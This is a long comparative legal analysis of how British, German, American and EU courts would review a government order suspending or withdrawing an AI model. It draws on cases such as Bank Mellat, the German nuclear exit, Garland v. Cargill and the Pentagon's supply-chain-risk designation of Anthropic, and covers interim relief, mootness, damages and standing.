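If a national government ordered a model off the market, the provider would rely on that country's constitution and statutes instead of the EU Charter. British judges would apply a proportionality test much like the EU's. German judges would scrutinize the order more strictly the closer it came to shutting the company out of its business. American judges have no general proportionality test. These differences matter most when a government acts against one model and leaves equally capable rivals on sale.

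### Britain and the one Iranian bank

Britain has no statute like the AI Act, but Parliament could give a minister the power to suspend dangerous models. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they could quash an order that the minister made under it. A company could also argue under the Human Rights Act 1998 that the order violated its right to its possessions, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

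The closest precedent is the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In October 2009 the Treasury barred Britain's financial sector from doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The order effectively closed the bank's British operations but did not affect other Iranian banks, according to barristers at Brick Court Chambers (2013).

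The judges applied a four-part test, asking whether the aim was important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, whether the measure was rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, and whether the order struck a fair balance between the bank's rights and the public interest. The last three parts match the EU's tests of suitability, necessity and balancing.

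In the lead judgment, Lord Sumption accepted that the possible consequences of nuclear proliferation were "quite serious enough to justify a precautionary approach" and that it was mainly for ministers to judge whether a measure would reduce the risk (UK Human Rights Blog, *Supreme Court*, 2013). But he also wanted "an exacting analysis of the factual evidence in defence of the measure" (UK Human Rights Blog, *An ABC on proportionality*, 2013).

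The Treasury's evidence failed that analysis, and the court quashed the order by five votes to four. The official summary, held by The National Archives, gives two reasons: the Treasury had not justified singling out Bank Mellat, and its justification in court differed from the one ministers had given Parliament. Ministers had cited the bank's own links to Iran's nuclear programme, but in court the Treasury relied mostly on the risk that any Iranian bank might unknowingly serve a customer involved in the programme. That risk was no greater at Bank Mellat than at its competitors.

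Lord Reed, one of the four dissenters, answered with evidence from a Treasury official. The official had admitted that the nuclear programme's suppliers could in principle use another Iranian bank, but also thought the order might lead British banks to wind down their business with Iran generally, as Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* recounts. On that view, an order against one bank could reduce the risk from all Iranian banks.

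*Bank Mellat* is very close to the case of an order against one AI model when rival models pose a similar risk. Suppose the minister suspends the model in the invented case, where the bypass works in 30% of attempts and the most helpful rival assists attackers in 28%. Attackers can switch models in minutes, much faster than a company can change banks, so the order may do even less good than the Treasury's did. The minister would have to explain what makes this model different. Perhaps criminals have published instructions for this bypass but not for the rival's, or the rival's provider has promised a fix by Friday. Either explanation could work if evidence supports it.

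Lord Reed's argument also applies here, since suspending one model might frighten other providers into fixing theirs. Four of the nine judges would have accepted a similar argument. The minister hardly needs it if the best rival model helps in only 4% of attempts, because the models then don't pose the same risk.

The minister would also have to give Parliament and the court the same justification for the order. Telling Parliament that this model is uniquely dangerous, then telling the court that all advanced models are dangerous, would repeat the Treasury's second mistake.

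But the ruling was close, and the Supreme Court has since been more deferential. In *Shvidler* (2025), it voted four to one to uphold sanctions that froze the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a businessman associated with the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich. The majority accepted that sanctions on one person could add to the pressure on Russia as part of a much larger programme, even if they achieved little alone. A minister could use the same reasoning to defend a suspension if it were the first step in a plan to test and restrict every comparable model, but the reasoning would help less without such a plan.

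### German pharmacies, pubs and nuclear plants

The German constitution, the Basic Law, would matter mainly if a German authority acted under German law, for example to protect national security, which the AI Act leaves to member states. If the Commission issued the order, the Federal Constitutional Court would not apply the Basic Law as long as EU law protected rights to an equivalent standard.

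Article 12 of the Basic Law protects the freedom to choose and practise an occupation. The main test comes from a 1958 case in which Bavaria refused a pharmacist a licence to open a shop in Traunreut because it thought the town did not need another pharmacy. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule behind the refusal and set out a graded scale of scrutiny.

Rules about how people do their work, such as opening hours, need only reasonable grounds of public interest. A requirement that people can meet by their own efforts, such as passing an exam, must protect an important public interest. A barrier they cannot influence, such as a cap on the number of pharmacies, is lawful only against serious dangers to an overwhelmingly important interest, and the state must show that those dangers are proven or highly probable. Bavaria feared that pharmacists facing more competition would sell medicines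 carelessly, but the judges did not think it had shown that danger to be proven or highly probable.

A German court would normally treat an order against one model as a rule about how the provider does its work, because the company can go on developing and selling others. German judges also consider how severely a measure affects a company in practice, so a firm with only one model could ask for stricter review. Preventing attacks on hospitals would be a sufficient aim even under the strictest review. The evidence requirement would be harder to meet, because "highly probable" is a much higher standard than the reasoned suspicion that satisfied the EU judges in *Pfizer*. An order that permanently shut a company out of AI development might therefore need better evidence in the German courts than a withdrawal needs in the EU courts.

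A German case resembles *Bank Mellat*. In 2008 the Constitutional Court considered smoking bans in Berlin and Baden-Württemberg that let pubs set aside a separate room for smokers. Small pubs with only one room could not do this and were losing customers. The court said the states could have banned smoking in every pub without exception, but once they tolerated some smoking, they could not put the heaviest burden on the smallest businesses. By the same reasoning, an authority that tolerates a 28% success rate in a rival model would have to explain why a 30% rate justifies a shutdown.

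Article 14 of the German Basic Law protects property. Germany's exit from nuclear power is the best guide to how it would apply to an order withdrawing an AI model. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, parliament brought forward the closure of all German reactors, and the energy companies sued. In 2016 the Constitutional Court largely upheld the law. It did not treat the closures as expropriation, because the state had not acquired the plants. It also held that parliament could react to Fukushima without new evidence of danger at the German reactors. However, the companies were entitled to compensation for some of the electricity they could no longer produce and for certain investments made in reliance on an earlier law.

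That last point is unlikely to help an AI provider much. The energy companies had relied on a statute extending their reactors' lives, which parliament reversed a few months later, but nobody has promised an AI company that its model may stay on sale until a given year.

A case about a shutdown ordered just after Fukushima, before parliament acted, would help the provider more. In March 2011 the state of Hesse used its emergency powers to order the two reactors at RWE's Biblis plant to shut down for three months. RWE challenged the order, and in 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court found it unlawful because the authority had not heard RWE beforehand and had not shown that the conditions for using its emergency power were met. The authority had to meet the terms of the statute even for a three-month shutdown, although parliament could later close reactors permanently because its view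 of the risk had changed. An emergency order against a model would resemble the Hessian order much more than the later law.

E.ON, another energy company, later sought about €380 million in damages, but a court in Hanover rejected the claim because E.ON had complied with the shutdown orders without challenging them.

Foreign providers have less protection under the Basic Law than under the Charter. The Basic Law reserves freedom of occupation for Germans and extends basic rights to domestic companies. The Constitutional Court has extended that protection to companies from other EU countries, but not to American ones. An American developer would have to sue through a European subsidiary or rely on ordinary German administrative law, which also requires orders to be proportionate.

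### Why American judges rarely weigh the burden

American courts review most economic regulation under the rational-basis test, which almost every measure passes. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The law exempted sellers of ready-made glasses, who posed much the same risk to people's eyes. The Court said the legislature might have had reasons for the difference and could address a problem one step at a time.

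American courts would usually accept the answer "we started with this one", which the UK Supreme Court rejected in *Bank Mellat*. The government would not even have to prove that the reason it offers was its real one, because any conceivable rational purpose is enough.

A company can bring a "class of one" claim if officials treat it worse than similar companies for no rational reason. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed such a claim by a homeowner whose village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. But AI models differ from one another more than water connections do, and a government lawyer could nearly always point to some difference in abilities, safeguards or users.

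The provider could instead seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually consider how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of measure the government took. Takings claims against safety orders tend to fail because of this last factor. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had made landowners cut down their red cedars because the trees carried a disease that killed apples. The Supreme Court required no compensation for the trees themselves. In a later case about beachfront land, it said that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless.

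As under Article 17 of the Charter, a provider would have a stronger takings claim after a deletion order than after a suspension. A successful claim would entitle the provider to compensation but would not put the model back online.

In the American litigation over bump stocks, challengers did better by disputing the agency's statutory power than by seeking compensation. Bump stocks let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the federal firearms agency declared them illegal and told owners to destroy them or hand them in. Owners who sought compensation lost in a federal appeals court in 2021. But in 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Garland v. Cargill* that the agency had no power to ban bump stocks because they did not meet the statute's definition of a machine gun, and it did not weigh the owners' losses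 against the risk of another massacre.

An AI provider in the United States is in much the same position. Unless it claims that the order violates free speech or that it was denied a hearing, it has to show that the statute does not authorise the order or that officials acted for a forbidden reason. The first argument is hard to win under the export-control statute. Another dispute has centred on officials' motives.

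### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Anthropic litigation concerns what the government buys, and no court in it has considered an order to withdraw a model from public use. But the litigation is the fullest American treatment so far of judicial deference and government motive in a case about an AI company.

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted the terms to allow "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February.

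The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government formally issued the designation on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

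On 26 March a judge in California blocked the president's instruction, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch to another supplier by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the parallel designation while the court heard the challenge to it.

### The August ruling on retaliation

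In its final ruling of 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions even without that speech, not just that it could lawfully have done so.

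Officials had supplied much of the evidence themselves. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". The only risk analysis was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated one business day after the announcement. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

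The government's other conduct suggested little fear of sabotage. The restrictions on Claude had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. The day after the designation, Michael emailed the company about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security. Officials later discussed how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

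The judge also found that the designation violated the statute, which applies to the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read this as covering secret attacks, not open disagreement over a contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining justification was its distrust of Anthropic. A British judge could have used that concession to decide the case under *Bank Mellat*.

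The statute also required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were unavailable. He had stated that they were, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any, and the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. American judges will therefore apply something like the EU's necessity test when Congress has written one into the law.

The government lost on nearly every claim, but it defeated the argument that the president had no constitutional power to give his instruction, as well as the claims against certain agencies.

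### The 2–1 decision the other way

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. This left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

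The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

The two courts looked at some of the same incidents and drew different conclusions. The judge in California noted that the refusals at one health agency came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix them. She also noted that the military dispute began with a question from one unnamed executive, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the Pentagon's uncertainty than to Anthropic's reassurances.

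Differences between the cases explain part of the split. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, while section 3252 requires "an adversary". The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The California judge reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by military contractors, for which the government admitted it had no statutory basis.

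Judge Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. Others have criticized the majority on the same point. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress's own words point to different threats. CCIA, the American parent of CCIA Europe, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a risk.

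The best argument for the majority is in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, the only group that filed a brief supporting the government in that court. The institute argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology endangers soldiers even if it never intends sabotage. This is a sensible reason not to buy from a company, but it doesn't settle whether Congress meant to treat such a company as a supply-chain risk.

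On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, a group of Catholic theologians and others supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicts that the court will grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

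### What carries over to a withdrawal from the public

A government has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to decide what everyone else may use, and American courts apply a less strict free speech test when officials manage government contracts. The California judge held that this test did not apply to Anthropic because the boycott and public condemnation went far beyond managing a contract. An order withdrawing a model from public use would be even less like an ordinary purchasing decision, so the stricter retaliation test should apply.

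A regulator would also find it harder to reuse the D.C. Circuit's answer to the retaliation claim. The Pentagon could point to a contract term that Anthropic had refused, but a regulator ordering a withdrawal has no contract with the provider. It might say that the provider had refused to install a safeguard, but it would then need to show that this refusal was the real reason for the order.

The deference is more likely to carry over. If judges accept the Pentagon's uncertainty about a model as sufficient grounds to act, they may also accept a security agency's uncertainty about a bypass. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a decision about the military's own systems, and a fear about how Claude might behave in a war is a weaker reason to stop a schoolteacher from using it than to keep it out of those systems.

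On the public evidence, a retaliation claim against the June export order would have been hard to win. Anthropic was already fighting the government in court, and a challenger could have argued that the order continued that dispute. However, the government had a report of an actual bypass, it also restricted OpenAI's newest model, and it lifted the controls once Anthropic had improved its safeguards. These facts suggest that officials would have issued the order even without a grudge. Anthropic would probably have needed private messages showing otherwise.

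### Misuse of powers in EU law

EU courts can annul a decision for misuse of powers, which occurs when an institution uses a power exclusively or mainly for a purpose other than the one it stated, or to evade a procedure that the Treaties prescribe. The applicant must prove this with objective, relevant and consistent evidence, and few succeed. In *Giuffrida* (1976), the Court of Justice annulled an appointment after the Council admitted that it had held the competition for the post solely to appoint an official who was already doing the job.

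Misuse of powers in the EU is harder to prove than retaliation in the United States. An American court requires the company to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the order, after which the government must prove that it would have acted anyway. In the EU, the company must prove that the improper purpose was the main one, and the burden does not shift. Suppose a commissioner is furious about a company's lobbying, but the company's model also has a dangerous bypass. The order would survive a misuse of powers claim if its main purpose was still to prevent attacks.

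A provider that suspects bias may do better to challenge the Commission's impartiality, which Article 41 of the Charter guarantees. In *August Wolff* (C-680/16 P, 2019), the Commission had restricted the use of a hormone cream on the advice of a scientific committee. The committee's lead expert worked for the German medicines agency, which was in litigation with the manufacturer over the same product. The Court of Justice annulled the decision because there was reasonable doubt about impartiality, and it did not require proof that the expert was biased.

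The Pentagon's designation would have been vulnerable to that argument because Michael wrote the risk analysis while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The Pentagon's own rules assigned the analysis to the Under Secretary for Intelligence. The Commission could avoid the problem by keeping officials in a dispute with a provider out of the assessment of its model.

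## Getting an order lifted before judgment

A provider can win its case and still lose most of the model's value, because a judgment can take years and newer systems can overtake a leading AI model within months. The makers of the slimming pills in *Artegodan* waited two years and eight months for a judgment, and Pfizer waited even longer for a ruling on its antibiotic. Interim relief, which suspends an order until the main judgment, may therefore be the only way for a provider to get the model back on sale through the courts while customers still want it.

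A very short order may expire before any judge has ruled. The provider and its customers then have to show that the court still has something to decide, or ask for compensation.

### The EU test

Suing the Commission does not stop its decision from taking effect. Article 278 TFEU lets the EU courts suspend the decision, and Article 279 lets them order any other necessary interim measure, such as an exemption for some customers. The president of the court usually rules on these requests alone.

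The European Court of Justice's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v Commission* (1996) sets out the test for suspending a decision before judgment. Britain had asked the court to suspend the beef ban. The applicant must show an arguable case and urgency, meaning a risk of serious and irreparable damage before judgment. The judge then weighs the applicant's interest in suspension against the interest in keeping the decision in force.

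An arguable case is the easiest part to establish. In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Cambridge Healthcare Supplies Ltd* (2001), a small British company wanted to keep selling phentermine, a slimming drug. The court's president thought the Commission had the better arguments so far, but he still considered urgency because the company's arguments were not "entirely without foundation". The doubts about Article 5(3) of the July regulation would easily meet that standard.

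### Why financial loss is rarely enough

Most applications fail because the company can't show urgency. EU judges normally treat financial loss as reparable, because a company that wins can claim compensation later. They make an exception if the company might not survive until the judgment, or if it would permanently lose its place in the market.

Cambridge Healthcare argued that phentermine brought in 35% to 40% of its turnover and that doctors would prescribe substitutes while the drug was off the market. In October 2000 the president of the Court of First Instance suspended the withdrawal for this company. He reasoned that patients would lose confidence in the drug, and that nobody could calculate the resulting loss accurately enough to compensate the company for it.

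The Commission appealed, and in April 2001 the president of the Court of Justice reversed that order. The company's only financial evidence was draft accounts that ended in March 1999, which did not show that the company was in danger. It might struggle to win back customers, but it had identified no legal or structural obstacle to doctors prescribing phentermine again after some advertising. He added that drug companies know regulators may have to intervene quickly, so they should prepare for the loss themselves. AI companies can expect the same answer, since they know from the AI Act that the Commission can withdraw a model.

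Pfizer had failed for similar reasons two years earlier. The Court of First Instance's *Economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health* (1999) reports that the company could still sell its antibiotic outside the Community, had not shown that its Belgian factory would close, and faced a ban that was due for review. The first point would also weaken an AI provider's case, since the provider could keep selling its model outside the EU.

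In the invented case, the provider loses €2 million a day, or €730 million in a year. That could ruin a start-up, but a company with a turnover of €20 billion would survive it. A large provider would do better to argue that it could never recover its market position. It could cite a decision by the European Commission (2026), which in June 2026 ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp during an antitrust investigation because it feared irreparable damage to competition between such assistants. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said that in fast-moving markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted", according to the Law Society Gazette's *Meta’s AI rivals must have WhatsApp access* (2026).

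A provider could cite this against the Commission. The Commission would reply that it had been protecting competition in the whole market, not one company's share of it, and that customers who can leave a model in a day can return just as quickly. That reply is sound unless the provider can show more lasting harm, such as large customers signing three-year contracts with a rival. Meta appealed in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May, so the General Court may have to consider how quickly harm in this market becomes permanent.

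The provider could also argue that if it had to wait two years for a judgment, nobody would want the model by then. That is true, but a court could still treat the lost sales as a financial loss.

Some companies do get orders suspended. In 2001, while still investigating IMS Health, the Commission ordered it to license its system for organising pharmaceutical sales data to competitors. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* recounts that the General Court suspended the order, and suggests that this helped put the Commission off interim measures for nearly two decades. Suspending the order posed no danger to the public, and competitors could not easily have given back the advantage of using IMS Health's property for two years. The closest equivalents for AI would be orders to hand over or delete a model's weights, since no later judgment could undo either.

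### Weighing a wrong suspension against a wrong refusal

Even an applicant with irreparable harm can lose. Britain told the Court of Justice that the beef ban affected exports worth 840 million ecus a year (the ecu was the euro's predecessor) and that the BSE crisis immediately threatened 55,000 jobs. The judges accepted that some of the harm might be irreparable but doubted that the ban had caused it, since demand had fallen a week before it, when British scientists announced the probable link to a human disease.

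The Court then compared the two possible mistakes. If it wrongly kept the ban, farmers would suffer losses that a later judgment could not fully repair, but if it wrongly lifted the ban, people might catch an incurable disease. The Court wrote that there could be "no hesitation" and refused to suspend the ban.

A judge would probably reason the same way about a bypass that helps attackers shut down hospitals. The competing interests are more evenly balanced if the likely crime is stealing credit card numbers, because banks can refund their customers. But the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024) shows that a public interest can prevail without any threat to health. Amazon had persuaded the General Court's president to suspend its duty to publish a database of the advertisements on its site. The Court of Justice's vice-president overturned that order, according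 to LexisNexis, partly because Amazon's existence and long-term development were not at risk and a suspension would delay achieving the aims of the Digital Services Act.

A provider that is refused interim relief may still win the main case, because judges who rule this early can be wrong about it. On a first look, the president in *Cambridge Healthcare* saw no reason to think that the Commission lacked the power to withdraw phentermine. Nineteen months later, the Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawal because the Commission lacked that power.

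A developer may also do better by asking the court to lift only part of the order. Britain asked, as a fallback, to be allowed to export beef from herds with no recorded cases of BSE, but the Court refused, largely because British records were too poor to show which herds an animal had lived in. In about 11,000 cases of the disease, nobody could identify the herd of origin.

An AI provider usually knows much more about its business customers than British officials knew about their cattle. In the invented case, the provider could ask the judge to exempt only the 2,000 firms that use the model internally, and offer to check each firm's staff accounts. The exemption would add little danger, so the balance of interests should favour it. But the provider would still have to show that it would itself suffer irreparable harm, and losing 2,000 paying customers is mainly a financial loss.

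### Whether the ruling can come in time

The beef order came seven weeks after Britain applied, which was fast. Cambridge Healthcare waited more than five months for its first ruling. A ten-day suspension, or even one as long as the American order of June 2026, would end before a ruling on either timescale.

The president can act sooner by freezing a decision until he has ruled on interim relief, even before the Commission has replied. Cambridge Healthcare obtained such a freeze, but only after two months. A judge could in principle grant one in a day, but would be reluctant to switch a model back on after hearing only from its provider that it was safe. In practice, a short suspension is therefore almost impossible to lift through interim relief. The Commission could abuse this by issuing one ten-day order after another, and a provider should point to any such pattern when applying for relief.

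### The American test

American judges use a similar test for a preliminary injunction, which blocks a government action until judgment. The Supreme Court set it out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about the Navy's use of sonar that might injure whales. The challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. The Court ruled for the Navy, mainly because it gave great weight to officers' views on the training they needed.

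The biggest difference from EU law is that a challenger needs more than an arguable case. That requirement would probably have defeated a challenge to the June order under the export statute, because the statute leaves little room for judicial review.

A free speech claim considerably strengthens the challenger's position. Under the leading opinion in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable harm, so a company that is likely to win on speech has little need to argue financial harm. The injunction Anthropic won in California in March 2026 against its designation as a supply-chain risk rested partly on a free speech claim.

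When a case involves no speech claim, the American rule on financial loss is close to the European one. The D.C. Circuit held in 1985 that a recoverable financial loss counts as irreparable only if it threatens the existence of the business. Legion, the legal software company that sued over the June order, seems to have had this rule in mind when it called its harm "existential", but it would have needed financial accounts to prove that.

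The public interest would have weighed partly against the order. The Next Web reports that the order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models. A challenger could have argued that this made it harder to find out how dangerous the models were.

An American judge can also issue a temporary restraining order within hours of a request, and it usually lasts up to 14 days. That is fast enough to respond to an emergency order, but Legion did not sue until 11 days after the shutdown, and customers had Fable 5 back eight days after it sued.

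### When the order ends before the case does

If Legion had not dropped its case once access returned, the government would almost certainly have asked the judge to dismiss it as moot, because federal courts rule only on live disputes. In *Eden, LLC v. Jim Justice* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to consider whether West Virginia's pandemic restrictions were constitutional because the governor had ended them and, Judge Harris wrote, there was "no reasonable chance" of their return.

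The Commerce Department applies the same idea to its own export orders. PolicyRisk's *Belgium Man Loses Long-Ended Export Ban Appeal* describes a 180-day ban that ended in February 2023. The people it covered appealed three years later, and the department dismissed the appeal as moot in May 2026. The result is not surprising after such a long delay, and no court was involved.

Legion could have relied on two exceptions. Under the voluntary cessation rule, the government cannot end a case by stopping the challenged conduct unless it shows that the conduct is not reasonably likely to happen again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken a man off the No Fly List and declared that they would not put him back based on the information they currently had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the declaration did not rule out listing him again if he did the same things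 in the future.

The letter that ended the June dispute gave even less assurance, since it lets the Commerce Department bring the controls back. The government could cite a recent case over a Transportation Department programme for disadvantaged businesses. Schwabe's *Court Dismisses Mid-America as Moot Following DOT's Interim Final Rule* reports that the judge dismissed the case as moot even though both sides asked him to continue. But the Transportation Department had changed the rule the plaintiffs were challenging, while the Commerce Department lifted one set of controls without giving up any of the power it had claimed.

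The other exception covers actions that are too short to litigate and likely to affect the same challenger again. The Supreme Court has treated two years as too short, so 18 days is too. Legion would have had to show a reasonable expectation, not just a theoretical possibility, that another order would cut it off, and its Canadian developers gave it a fair argument for that. The case would probably have survived on one of these grounds, but Legion had its model back and little reason to keep paying for litigation.

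EU courts also stop a case once the applicant has nothing to gain from it, but they are more willing to continue after a decision has ended. Annulling a decision cancels it from the start, whereas lifting it only ends its future effects. In *Abdulrahim* (2013), the Court of Justice let a man challenge his listing as an associate of al-Qaeda after the EU had removed him from the list, because a judgment could help restore his reputation. An applicant may also continue if the authority could repeat the unlawful act, or if annulment would support a claim for damages. A provider could therefore probably get a ruling on whether Article 5(3) is valid even after a ten-day suspension had ended.

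### Compensation for an unlawful order

Artegodan, the German company the slimming pill cases are named after, got the Commission's decision annulled and then sought about €1.65 million in damages from the Commission, but lost. In *Artegodan v Commission and Germany* (2012), the European Court of Justice explained that an unlawful decision can lead to damages only if the EU committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to give rights to individuals. The claimant must also prove its loss and show that the breach caused it.

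The Commission lacked the power to act, but rules that divide power between authorities exist mainly to keep those authorities in balance. A company can get damages for a breach of them only if the Commission also broke a rule that protects the company. The conditions for withdrawing a medicine do protect the company, but the Court found that the Commission had respected them. Doctors had come to agree that an obesity drug should work in the long term, and that consensus could justify a withdrawal just as new data could.

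This ruling weakens the argument, based on the 2002 judgment, that the Commission cannot withdraw an AI model without new test results. If experts came to agree on a stricter standard for safeguards, the Commission might be able to apply it to old results.

It also means that a provider's best argument for annulling an emergency order may not win it damages. If the Court held that only the Parliament and the Council could create the power in Article 5(3), the Commission would have broken a rule about the division of powers. To get damages, the provider would also have to show something like a serious and disproportionate interference with its freedom to conduct a business. The first provider to sue may find damages especially hard to get. When the General Court rejected Artegodan's claim in 2010, it partly excused the Commission because the law was unclear and there was no similar precedent,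 and both would be true of the first withdrawal of an AI model.

This combination of rules is somewhat unfair because judges refuse interim relief on the ground that the company can claim compensation later, then refuse compensation because the authority's mistake was not serious enough. Artegodan called this a "double penalty". In *Euroalliages* (2001), the President of the Court of Justice had already held that doubts about whether a company would get damages do not make its financial loss irreparable. A provider that loses €20 million during an unlawful ten-day suspension may therefore well have to bear the whole loss.

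A company would fare no better in the United States. The federal government is generally immune from damages claims over decisions of this kind, so the company could argue only that the government had taken its property, which is a difficult argument to win.

### Who can sue

The provider can always challenge an order addressed to it, but it may not want to. In June 2026, Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and a customer brought the lawsuit.

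A European customer probably could not bring its own case, and intervening in support of the provider would do little to show urgency. Several farming associations supported Pfizer, according to Times Higher Education. On appeal, the European Court of Justice held in *Pfizer Animal Health SA and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (1999) that only harm to the party seeking the suspension counts towards urgency, so interveners cannot claim relief for their own losses.

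In the invented case, some of the 3,000 firms might go bankrupt but cannot sue, and the provider, which can, is rich enough to survive. The judge may consider the firms' losses when balancing the interests, as the president did with the slimming clinics that Cambridge Healthcare said would close. But the only evidence about the clinics was a letter from one clinic's director, and the president gave it no weight. A provider should therefore collect accounts from its most vulnerable customers before it applies.

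A national government could also ask the Court to lift the order. Member states can challenge a Commission decision without showing that it concerns them individually, and in the beef case the Court let Britain rely on harm to a whole sector of its economy, including lost jobs. A government whose hospitals or software industry depended on a model could rely on similar harm, if it was willing to argue publicly that a model the Commission considered dangerous should stay online.

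Individual users can almost never bring a case in the EU courts on their own. In the United States, they must show a concrete injury. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that wanting to read other people's posts did not give social media users standing to sue over government pressure on platforms. Someone who has lost a service they paid for has a stronger claim to standing. Under an order like the one in June, the French student in Boston would be the user best placed to sue, because the order itself barred her from the model and she could argue that it violated her freedom of speech.
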